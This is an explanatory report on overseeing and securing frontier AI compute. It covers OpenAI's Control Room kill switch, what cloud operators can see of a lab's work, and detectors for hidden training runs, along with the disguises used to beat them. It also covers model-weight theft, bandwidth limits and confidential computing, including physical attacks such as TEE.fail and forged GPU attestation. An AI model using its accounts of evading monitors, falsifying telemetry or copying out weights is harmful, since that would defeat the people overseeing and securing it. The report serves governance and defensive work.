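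Control Room now runs across OpenAI's research infrastructure. The systems that serve ChatGPT and other products to customers are separate, and Raj reports that they already have tools for taking a model down. The public evidence of how well Control Room works comes from OpenAI itself. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

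If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers. At launch this rule applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI also continually checks for models running outside the system. Refusing by default keeps a failure from leaving models unsupervised, but it gives other parties a new way to stop OpenAI's research. Without switching off any servers, a cloud operator or an intruder could halt output from every job that follows the rule by cutting the connection between Control Room and the engines.

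## What operators can read and copy

Microsoft says it cut off Unit 8200 without opening any of the unit's files. Brad Smith told employees that the review relied on Microsoft's business records, including how much storage the Israeli defense ministry was using in the Netherlands.

Operators may be able to see three levels of information about a workload. Usage data includes hours, power draw and the volume of network traffic. Stored data includes training text, checkpoints and other files on disk. Memory holds everything the workload is using at that moment, normally including the model weights in readable form, because the GPUs have to calculate with them. The table shows who can see each level by default, before a tenant adds its own encryption and without anyone breaking in.

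| | Colocation | Bare metal | Managed cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data about use | Facility operator sees power and heat; tenant sees the rest | Cloud operator sees hours, power and traffic | Cloud operator sees the same, and often how busy each machine is |
| Stored data | Tenant | Tenant, plus the cloud operator for storage it supplies | Tenant, plus the cloud operator's systems, which usually hold the keys |
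| Memory of a running workload | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant, plus the hypervisor if the operator built it to allow this |

Cloud operators already collect much of the data about usage for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues examined providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that some also measure how busy each accelerator's cores and memory are. Providers don't normally collect a customer's code, data or training settings.

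An operator that resells a tenant's product learns about the tenant's business. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 while competing with it in AI. According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges in its confidential filing for a stock market listing that its cloud partners can see its pricing and commercial terms, and that this could influence how much computing they allocate to it.

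An operator's access to stored data depends mostly on who holds the encryption keys. Cloud operators usually keep the keys to customers' disks, so the encryption protects against someone who steals a disk but not against the operator. On bare metal, the operator could use the BMC to restart a server from the operator's own disk image and read any local disk the tenant left unencrypted. The restart would stop the workload, so the tenant would probably notice.

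Reading a workload's memory need not interrupt it. A hypervisor can already copy a running virtual machine's ordinary memory for live migration, so an operator could write a hypervisor that keeps the copy. On bare metal, an operator may be able to read memory through the DPU or the BMC. A colocation landlord would have to physically attack the running machine.

### Telling training from inference

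Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider could probably distinguish large training runs from inference without reading any content. They expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant load, with servers exchanging data in regular patterns and sending little traffic to the internet. The provider would have to see a customer's code or files to check which model the customer had deployed or what data the customer had used for training.

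Billing records alone give an upper limit on the size of a training run. The fictional lab's 53,000 GPUs can each perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. Even at full speed, which real runs don't reach, they would need almost nine days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which a since-rescinded US executive order required developers to report a run. If the lab had rented the machines for only a week, the cloud operator could be sure that no run there had crossed the threshold, though the lab might have done part of the work elsewhere.

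In 2024 the evidence for more detailed classification was limited. Researchers had distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy, but they had mostly run the test jobs themselves on only a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm went to a regulator, and that customers might disguise their work.

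Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested such disguises. Once a second, they recorded nine measurements that NVIDIA's GPUs report through standard software, including power, temperature and memory in use. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It mislabeled about 3% of the non-training runs as training, so a provider checking 10,000 non-training jobs could expect about 300 false alarms.

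The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and retraining the classifier on the results. The classifier's accuracy averaged 95.2% on types of disguise it hadn't seen, but fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases. The test assumes that nobody has falsified the measurements, but a bare-metal tenant could falsify them because it runs the operating system that reports them.

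A sensor outside the server avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and measured the current 10 million times per second. They used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power at the end of each step, when the GPU updates the weights.

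The researchers' four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. The hardest to detect updated only a small set of added parameters and hid those updates among decoy inference. A detector trained on the other three disguises caught it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the power dip raised this to at least 98%. However, the researchers designed that rule with this disguise in mind, so the lower figures are a better guide to how a detector would handle a new one. The experiment used a single GPU, and attaching probes throughout a large cluster would be a major project.

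*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses workloads disguised in unfamiliar ways. Its method compares the current with the work an operator has declared, and one of its detectors learns without examples of training workloads or evasion.

A facility operator's power meter is a much cruder instrument, but it may be enough to tell training from inference. The GPUs in a large training run all exchange results at the same moments, about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a rhythm that inference lacks. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centers where these shared peaks left about 3% of power capacity spare during training, compared with about 21% during inference.

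*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm in power use even when it drifts. In simulations, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs using two meter readings per second, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each step and hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small-scale training tests, this disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

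The readings did not come from a real data center, and other loads with a similar rhythm would also trigger the detector. The main simulations assume that power equipment passes the fluctuations through to the meter, but NVIDIA has added energy storage to the power supplies of its GB300 racks to smooth them out. In the fictional case, the facility operator could probably tell when the lab was training if the lab made no effort to hide it, but equipment installed to protect the grid might obscure the signal.

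### Limits on an operator's own staff

Cloud operators say they restrict what their employees can see. The simplest restriction is to require approval and keep a log. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google's Access Approval let customers accept or reject a support engineer's request to see their data. Customer Lockbox doesn't apply in some emergencies or to legal demands for data. The operator runs the approval system and writes the log, so customers have to trust the operator to report any exceptions.

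Customers can also keep the encryption keys themselves. A cloud service usually encrypts each disk with its own data key, then encrypts that data key with a master key. If the customer keeps the master key outside the cloud, the operator can't decrypt a stored disk until the customer approves a request to unlock its data key. The operator's equipment then holds the data key for as long as the disk is in use. Customers can also encrypt files inside their own operating system, so that the operator stores only encrypted data, but the customer's key and the decrypted weights are still in the server's memory.

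AWS, Amazon's cloud division, makes the strongest public claim about memory. It says its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines, gives no employee any way to log in to a host server or read a customer's memory or encrypted storage. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of commands, which AWS logs and audits, and none of them returns customer data. As a result, engineers sometimes can't diagnose a fault on the server where it occurs and have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware.

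In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design, according to Redford's *Public Report* (2023). AWS reports that NCC found no gaps "as a matter of design" that would undermine the claims, and cites an NCC review of its managed Kubernetes service with a similar result. These reviews are better evidence than a promise because a named outside firm did them, but AWS paid for them, and a sound design doesn't prove that every production server follows it.

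AWS has since proved mathematically that the code of one small program keeps each customer's data private during the main operations of starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes the program, which controls all access to virtual machines' memory. The proofs assume that the hardware and the compiler work correctly, and AWS plans to let third parties inspect them and the code. The program launched on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processors, which are CPUs, not GPUs, so for now the proofs provide little assurance about AI weights on a GPU server. Confidential computing, which encrypts data in use, is meant to protect those weights from the operator.

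### Could a cloud company copy Claude?

Anthropic's model weights are stored in data centers owned by its competitors. In November 2025, when Microsoft became the third large cloud company to host Claude, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that a corporate espionage team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could extract the weights if a senior executive backed it. He said the team could get unlimited physical access to the servers by altering access logs or rerouting a new machine's traffic. Because Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against such teams, Habryka concluded that it was probably violating its own policy.

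Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in all its cloud environments but couldn't discuss particular partners. Another Anthropic employee said the policy didn't cover this scenario. The policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", which it defined by their access to systems that process the weights. Habryka thought no ordinary reader would count a cloud company's executives as Anthropic's insiders. The employee later said he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights, which would leave out most of the cloud companies' staff. He guessed that people without that access would find it hard to take the weights.

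One commenter cited Amazon's Nitro design and NCC's review as evidence that standing beside a server doesn't give anyone access to its data. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating its protections. NCC's findings, as AWS reports them, concern logins, commands and stored data, so they don't settle whether a physical attack could succeed. A theft would also be a serious crime against a major customer. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence of an attempt.

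### Copying out and outbound bandwidth

Cloud operators routinely copy customers' data to make backups, replace failed disks or, with a system like Singularity, move a job. An operator that wanted to keep such a copy wouldn't have to send it through the customer's outside connection.

Anyone else who steals a model remotely has to move it over a network, and frontier models are large. The trillion-parameter model's weights take up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits, at one byte each, and its full training checkpoint takes up about 12 TB.

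| Outbound speed | Weights (1 TB) | Full checkpoint (12 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 16 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 27 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 111 days |

A thief copying the weights at 100 Gbit/s would finish before anyone had read the first alert, but at 10 Mbit/s security staff would have more than a week to notice the transfer and block it. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would halve these times, though it would probably reduce the model's quality somewhat.

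Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the company's model weights, so that unusual traffic stands out and staff can block it. In May 2025 the company called these controls preliminary. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would struggle to copy the weights before being detected. It said it might later have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

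A tight limit on outbound traffic suits training better than inference, because training sends little data out. If the lab used all 53,000 GPUs for inference and each produced 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at four bytes per token, the answers alone would need about 1.7 Gbit/s. At that rate, someone could copy the weights out in 80 minutes. Even with a limit only 1% above normal traffic, they could do it in about five and a half days, so the lab would also need to check where the data was going.

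Anthropic combines bandwidth limits with two-party control. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic requires companies that host its models to have equivalent controls, including access approval and audit logs. Bandwidth limits mainly stop remote thieves and the lab's own staff, but in the fictional case the cloud operator runs the network and could lift them, and someone inside the building could carry out a disk.

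### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines the five security levels that are the usual standard for these protections. Each level is based on the attackers it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
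| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

*Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, according to a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. In 2025, Anthropic set out to stop roughly the attackers covered by SL3, except insiders who can already reach the systems that process the weights. It also excluded state hackers who target the company specifically.

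Two years later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) began turning the top level into concrete requirements. Its first version concentrates on work that organizations have to plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. A lab that rents space in an existing hall can't make such changes by itself, so its landlord and cloud operator partly determine the level it can reach. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national program to bring American AI systems to the top level.

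In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the framework to the methods and design knowledge behind AI models. It lists 44 ways to steal these insights and proposes five separate "insight security levels". A developer can keep its weights in a few well-guarded places, but its insights are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and someone can pass one on in a short conversation. Limits on outbound bandwidth don't protect insights, because a page of text takes about two milliseconds to send at 10 Mbit/s.

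## How confidential computing shields a workload on a GPU

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that let a tenant run a workload on someone else's machines without the operator being able to read it. Without these features, an operator could read the prompts, the answers, the intermediate results the model stores for each conversation, and the weights while a language model answers requests (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). Confidential computing encrypts this data whenever it travels between chips. It also lets the tenant check that the protection is on before sending anything secret.

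### Whom the tenant has to trust

A threat model defines which attackers a defense should stop and which it leaves out. In confidential computing on a GPU, the tenant trusts the chip makers and its own software, but not the cloud operator's hypervisor, host operating system or staff, or other customers on the same machine.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), an NVIDIA white paper, describes which attacks confidential computing on the company's GPUs is meant to stop. The design should stop software attacks, attempts to reinstall outdated versions with known flaws, and attempts to record an encrypted message and send it again. It should also stop basic physical attacks, such as probing the memory chips or PCIe, the standard connection between a server's processor and its GPUs. The white paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and researchers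 have since defeated some confidential computing protections with physical access. It also excludes denial of service, so the design does not prevent an operator from stopping the workload.

The tenant depends on at least two chip makers, Intel or AMD for the processor and NVIDIA for the GPU. These companies control the keys that authenticate their chips' attestation reports, and they sign the chips' firmware. Confidential computing therefore offers little protection against NVIDIA itself or a government that could compel NVIDIA.

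### From start-up to the release of the key

Suppose a lab encrypts its model weights, uploads them to the cloud operator's storage, and keeps the key on its own server, which the operator can't reach.

The operator switches the GPU into confidential mode and starts a protected virtual machine on the CPU, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. It also records a hash of the software that the virtual machine started with, called a measurement.

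The GPU then has to identify itself. NVIDIA fuses a unique secret key into each GPU at manufacture and says the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the system, describes a chain of five certificates that links this key to NVIDIA's root certificate. A verifier that trusts the root certificate can therefore recognize a genuine GPU it has never encountered. The GPU also combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a separate key for signing reports, so changing the firmware changes the signing key.

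The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU now agree on a shared encryption key, using Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In the textbook version, both sides start with the same number *g* and large prime number *p*. The driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *g<sup>a</sup>* mod *p*, the remainder after dividing *g<sup>a</sup>* by *p*. The GPU picks a secret number *b* and sends *g<sup>b</sup>* mod *p*. Each side can then compute *g<sup>ab</sup>* mod *p*, but the hypervisor can't feasibly compute it from the messages it carries between them. The hypervisor might try to pose as the GPU and run a separate exchange with each side, but the certificates prevent this because it has no key whose certificate leads back to NVIDIA's root.

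The next step is attestation, which means checking signed statements from the hardware about what it is and what software it started. The processor signs a report on the virtual machine, and the GPU signs one on its firmware and configuration. A verifier compares both with a list of known-good measurements. NVIDIA offers a verification service, and tenants can also run the check themselves. The reports normally have to include a fresh random number from the verifier, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

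Software inside the virtual machine generates a fresh key pair and puts the public key in the signed report. If everything matches, the lab's key server encrypts the key to the weights with that public key, so that only this virtual machine can decrypt it, and sends it to the virtual machine. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted channel.

This order protects the weights against several tricks by the operator. If the operator leaves confidential mode off or installs outdated firmware, the reports won't match and the lab will withhold the key. The measurement will also change if the operator adds a program to the virtual machine to copy out the weights. However, a match only shows that the expected software started. If the lab's own inference program has a flaw that lets outsiders read files, the reports will still match.

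Attestation also makes the lab depend on whoever runs the verification service. If the lab's key server requires a response from NVIDIA's online service, an outage of that service would prevent new virtual machines from getting the key, though workloads that already have it would keep running. For its newest racks, NVIDIA also supports checks against stored results and checks without any outside connection.

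### What is encrypted, and what the chip package protects

Confidential computing encrypts data wherever it leaves a chip's package, the sealed unit that contains the chip, with some exceptions in older GPUs. The data is unencrypted inside the processor and the GPU because they have to calculate with it. The processor encrypts what it writes to its separate memory chips.

The processor bars other devices from the protected memory, so data passes between the processor and the GPU through an unprotected area called a bounce buffer. The driver encrypts the data before putting it there, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. The hypervisor can read or alter the buffer, but the buffer holds only ciphertext, and each message carries a tag that reveals any change. The two sides also count messages and use the count in the encryption, so if an attacker resends an old message, decryption fails.

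The GPU's own memory consists of stacks of chips in the same package as the processor cores. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of confidential computing on processors and GPUs, reports that the H100 doesn't encrypt this memory. The GPU's access controls protect it, as does the difficulty of tapping microscopic wires inside a sealed package. According to the study, the next generation, Blackwell, does encrypt its memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur refer to keys that encrypt and decrypt GPU memory, but they don't distinguish Blackwell from the H100's generation, so their description doesn't settle how much Blackwell still relies on the package for protection.

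In confidential mode, the GPU also restricts its maintenance channels. On an ordinary server, an administrator logged in to the BMC can see detailed information about the GPUs, including performance counters, which record how the chip spends its time. A GPU in confidential mode gives the BMC only anonymous data about its health. It also disables its hardware debugging port and its performance counters, which an observer might use to infer what the workload is doing. NVIDIA's development mode leaves the encryption on but the counters open, so a tenant should refuse to release its key to a GPU in that mode.

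### From Hopper to Vera Rubin

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100. At first, a protected virtual machine could use only one GPU, and one GPU is too small for a frontier model. The operator could instead give all eight GPUs in a server to a single virtual machine in a mode called Protected PCIe. In this mode, NVIDIA left the traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted to improve performance. It also extended attestation to the four NVLink switches. Someone who tapped the NVLink connections inside the server could therefore read the results the GPUs exchange.

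Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink in hardware, and a protected virtual machine can use up to eight of these GPUs. Data still passes through bounce buffers on most systems. Blackwell also supports inline encryption, which lets the GPU work with the protected memory directly, but the processor and any PCIe switch between them must support it too. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in protected environments, wrote in June 2026 that the wider software, including the Linux kernel, didn't yet support inline encryption.

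Blackwell's largest systems lack these protections. Racks such as Lenovo's GB300 model pair the GPUs with NVIDIA's own Grace processor, and NVIDIA's comparison of its processors lists confidential computing as not available on Grace. The sequence can't begin without a protected virtual machine on the processor, so Blackwell's protections apply to servers with Intel or AMD processors.

NVIDIA's current platform, Vera Rubin, replaces Grace with a processor called Vera, which supports confidential computing. NVIDIA says its 72-GPU rack is the first in which one trusted environment covers the whole rack. The rack encrypts traffic between processors and GPUs, between GPUs, and to other devices such as network cards. Attestation also covers the network cards. Encryption matters more in a rack than in an eight-GPU server because NVLink traffic leaves each server over connections that someone could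 more easily reach.

| System | Largest protected unit | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 GPU | Encrypted | Not used |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | Readable |
| Blackwell with Intel or AMD processors | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Blackwell with Grace processors | None | Readable | No protected environment |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted |

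### Google's and AMD's accelerators

Google designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system that runs Gemini models on personal data from users' devices. The ordinary processors run AMD's protected virtual machines. TPUs of the sixth generation and later run in what Google calls a hardened platform, whose privacy properties it describes as "comparable to" those of a typical trusted environment. Nobody can open a command line on these machines, even in an emergency, and the machines check one another's attestation before exchanging encrypted data.

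The threat model differs from NVIDIA's because Google is the chip designer, the cloud operator and the verifier. The machines check one another against Google's internal reference values, and a user's device accepts a server if it holds a secret key provided by Google. The system can therefore protect users from individual Google employees, but users still have to trust the company. Google has published fingerprints of the software and had NCC Group examine the system, and it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* now lists a model, TPU 8tx, for "secure and confidential inference". Google Cloud also offers the NVIDIA approach, which it combines with Intel's TDX to host Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

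AMD's processors have supported protected virtual machines for years, but it has published less about its accelerators. AMD (2026) announced its MI400 series with secure boot, encrypted links between GPUs and unspecified "hardware-based protections". AMD's brochure for Helios, the rack built from these GPUs, also lists device attestation and memory encryption. The announcement doesn't explain how a tenant would verify any of these protections.

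### What the protection costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid made the most detailed measurements of how protection affects speed on Blackwell GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in showing a small slowdown, but their method was careful. They ran every workload with and without protection on the same GPUs and disks, using one server with an Intel Xeon processor and eight B200 GPUs. They didn't test whether the protection works.

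| Workload | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, unmodified software | 1 | 34% to 39% less output |
| Inference, adapted software | 1 | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| Inference on a 229-billion-parameter model | 4 | 1.5% less output |
| Inference on the same model | 8 | 2.8% to 3.6% less output |
| Inference on the same model, short answers | 8 | 14% less output |
| Training two models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters | 8 | 11% to 13% more time |

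The calculations take almost no extra time because the GPU does them on unencrypted data. The delays come from communication. Each command the processor sends to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In one test, the inference software vLLM sent the GPU about 185 commands for each step of generating text. At 12.25 extra microseconds per command, the expected delay was about 2.27 milliseconds per step, and the measured delay was 2.28. A step normally took 4.5 milliseconds, so output fell by a third. Bundling many commands into one removes most of this delay. Larger batches also help because each step takes longer while the delay stays the same.

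The losses of 34% to 39% had a different cause. The inference software SGLang normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish. Moving the copy to a separate worker program nearly eliminated the loss. Tinfoil lists SGLang among the programs that NVIDIA has adapted, but Asad and Grunseid found the loss in the version they downloaded and needed a modified version to remove it. The loss an operator sees may therefore depend on which version it runs.

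Encrypting NVLink reduced the speed of transfers between GPUs by 11% to 18%, and software can't remove this slowdown. Its effect on a workload depends on how often the GPUs communicate. When Asad and Grunseid split a model so that every GPU had to exchange results at each layer, the performance penalty grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With another model, divided in a way that avoided most of these exchanges, the penalty fell from 11% to 2%. Training slows down more than most inference because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data at every step. NVIDIA's claim that Blackwell eliminated the trade-off between security and performance is therefore close to true for well-configured inference but not for training.

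*TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), from another vendor, Phala, supports this explanation. On a B300 GPU, matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of normal speed, while inference lost time in the connection between the virtual machine and the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* had already traced the main slowdowns on Hopper to the same connection, where PCIe transfers are encrypted and each GPU program takes longer to start.

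Loading a model also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers from processor to GPU at 3.5 GB per second in confidential mode and 51.6 GB per second without it. If eight GPUs each load an eighth of a 1 TB model at these rates, loading takes about 36 seconds instead of 2.4. This rarely matters, because the weights then stay on the GPUs. The protection uses 0.7 GB of each GPU's memory and doesn't increase power use. Engineers can't use their usual tools for finding slow code, because those need the counters that confidential mode disables.

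All of these tests ran on a single server. A network card can normally read a GPU's memory directly and send the data to another server, but Blackwell blocks this in confidential mode. The data has to pass through both servers' processors instead, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this slows a job that spans several servers.

### The 100 MW cluster

The lab in the fictional case can't switch on confidential computing because its 740 racks contain Grace processors. To protect its workload, it would have to rent either Vera Rubin racks or servers with Intel or AMD processors and eight Blackwell GPUs each. It would need about 6,600 of those servers to hold 53,000 GPUs. For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's figure is 40,000 GPUs in a 100 MW data center, which is about 560 racks.

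The lab rents bare-metal servers, but Intel's and AMD's protections work through virtual machines, so the lab would also have to run its software in a protected virtual machine. It could install its own hypervisor or let the cloud operator run one. The operator's hypervisor would not be able to read the virtual machine's memory.

| | What the cloud operator could read before | What it could read with confidential computing |
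|---|---|---|
| Hours, power draw, volume of traffic | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoints on the operator's storage | Yes, unless the lab encrypted them | Only ciphertext, if the lab keeps the key |
| Prompts, data and weights in memory | Possibly, through the DPU or BMC | Only ciphertext outside the chips |
| Traffic between GPUs in a protected unit | With a physical tap | Only ciphertext |
| Traffic between servers or racks | Yes, unless the lab encrypted it | Yes, unless the lab encrypts it |

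The last row matters most for training. A run on 53,000 Blackwell GPUs would consist of about 6,600 separate protected units, exchanging results over a network that the cloud operator runs. The lab would have to encrypt this traffic between the virtual machines, and the network would probably slow the run considerably because it could not access GPU memory directly. Even if the whole cluster slowed by only the 11% to 13% measured on one server, a 90-day run would take 10 to 12 days longer and cost about $50 million to $60 million more, at the assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour. Vera Rubin should reduce the problem, because its protected units are nine times as large and its network cards can join the trusted environment. NVIDIA promises nearly normal speed, but so far this is only the vendor's claim.

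Inference suits confidential computing better than training does. Each copy of the model can run within one server or rack, so the lab doesn't have to send the model's internal traffic across the operator's network. If confidential computing cut output by 3%, the lab would lose the equivalent of about 1,600 of its 53,000 GPUs. The operator could still tell training from inference by how the power draw rises and falls, because confidential computing doesn't hide electricity use.

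The cloud operator can still stop the lab's workload. It can switch off the servers through the BMC, disconnect the network or shut down the protected virtual machines, and Nertney and Mandakolathur acknowledge that software can't block such actions. Stopping the machines doesn't expose the model, because the keys that protect the memory disappear when a virtual machine shuts down or a GPU resets. The operator can then rent the servers to another customer, but it can't restart the lab's model unless the lab's key server releases the key again.

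## Where confidential computing fails against the operator

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* presents confidential computing as a way to run a model on a company's machines without having to trust the company. This works only if the keys that sign attestation reports stay secret, nobody has tampered with the hardware, whoever verifies the reports is honest, and the software identified in the reports is sound. If any of these conditions fails, the lab in the fictional case could unknowingly give the cloud operator its model.

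### Physical attacks on encrypted memory

In October 2025 researchers published three attacks on the memory that the processor encrypts. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot on the server's motherboard.

| Attack | Systems | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (KU Leuven, University of Birmingham) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Read and write access to memory protected by Intel's SGX, and a way past AMD's SEV-SNP |
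| WireTap (Georgia Tech, Purdue) | Third-generation Intel Xeon servers with DDR4 memory | Keys that sign SGX attestation reports |
| TEE.fail (Georgia Tech, Purdue) | Newer Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 servers with DDR5 memory | An Intel key behind SGX and TDX attestation, and signing keys from inside a protected AMD virtual machine |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. TEE.fail matters most for the lab because it works against DDR5, the memory in current AI servers.

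The attack equipment is cheap. KU Leuven puts the Battering RAM module at less than 50 euros. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that their setup cost under $1,000 and that a hobbyist could build it from secondhand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness, the processor's deterministic memory encryption. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes, so someone watching the memory traffic can recognize a repeated value without decrypting it. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this protection on servers to encrypt up to 1 TB.

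The most damaging result of TEE.fail was that the researchers extracted an Intel signing key from a processor that had every security update and passed Intel's own checks. With this key, they could sign a report stating that any software on any machine was running in a protected environment.

### What a stolen processor key does to GPU attestation

Chuang and colleagues attacked the processor's half of the attestation, then found that they could present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They did this without breaking into an NVIDIA GPU or extracting its signing key. They tried it on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala for running programs under TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection.

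The news article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* says that TEE.fail defeats NVIDIA's confidential computing. This is a little too broad, since the GPU still encrypts its traffic and protects its own keys. But a GPU report only shows that a genuine GPU somewhere is in the right state. The tenant relies on the processor's report to know that the GPU is serving the tenant's protected virtual machine.

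Suppose the lab in the fictional case has moved to Intel servers with Blackwell GPUs, and the cloud operator has one stolen Intel key. The operator could start an ordinary virtual machine, forge the processor's report and attach a report from a real GPU. Unless the lab had another way to identify the machine, its key server would accept the reports and release the key to the weights. The operator wouldn't have to touch any of the lab's 6,600 servers, because it could take the Intel key from a processor in another building. Intel could revoke a stolen key, but only after somebody noticed the theft.

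The researchers tested Intel and AMD processors, so their results don't show whether the same approach would work on Vera, the processor in NVIDIA's newest racks.

### Why Intel and AMD won't fix it

Neither AMD nor Intel disputes the findings. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), published the same day, says the research doesn't change Intel's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

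After the two DDR4 attacks, Intel had already decided not to file a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of security flaws, because its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data, as an Intel publication had stated in 2021. It recommended an integrity feature on its newer processors against attacks that redirect memory, like Battering RAM. The feature doesn't address attacks like TEE.fail, which only read the memory traffic. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also said that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic as of 2026.

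The vendors can fairly say that they never promised to stop these attacks, but their customers could reasonably expect it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, describes the technology as able to keep a cloud provider, such as Microsoft Azure, from seeing the computation. NVIDIA's white paper lists probing the memory chips among the basic physical attacks that its design should stop. But that design depends on a processor from Intel or AMD, and both companies exclude such attacks from the threats they claim to protect against.

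### The operator has the physical access

An attack that requires opening a server is a small risk for a company that keeps its servers in its own locked building, but a larger one for a tenant, because the people who can open the tenant's server work for the parties that the encryption is supposed to keep out.

TEE.fail requires both physical access to the server and the ability to modify its operating system, which the researchers used to control what the processor did while they recorded its memory traffic. In the fictional case, the facility operator's technicians can reach the boards but have no accounts on the servers. The cloud operator has the accounts, and it can send its own staff into the building or pay for remote hands. Fitting an interposer requires shutting the server down, but an hour offline looks like an ordinary repair.

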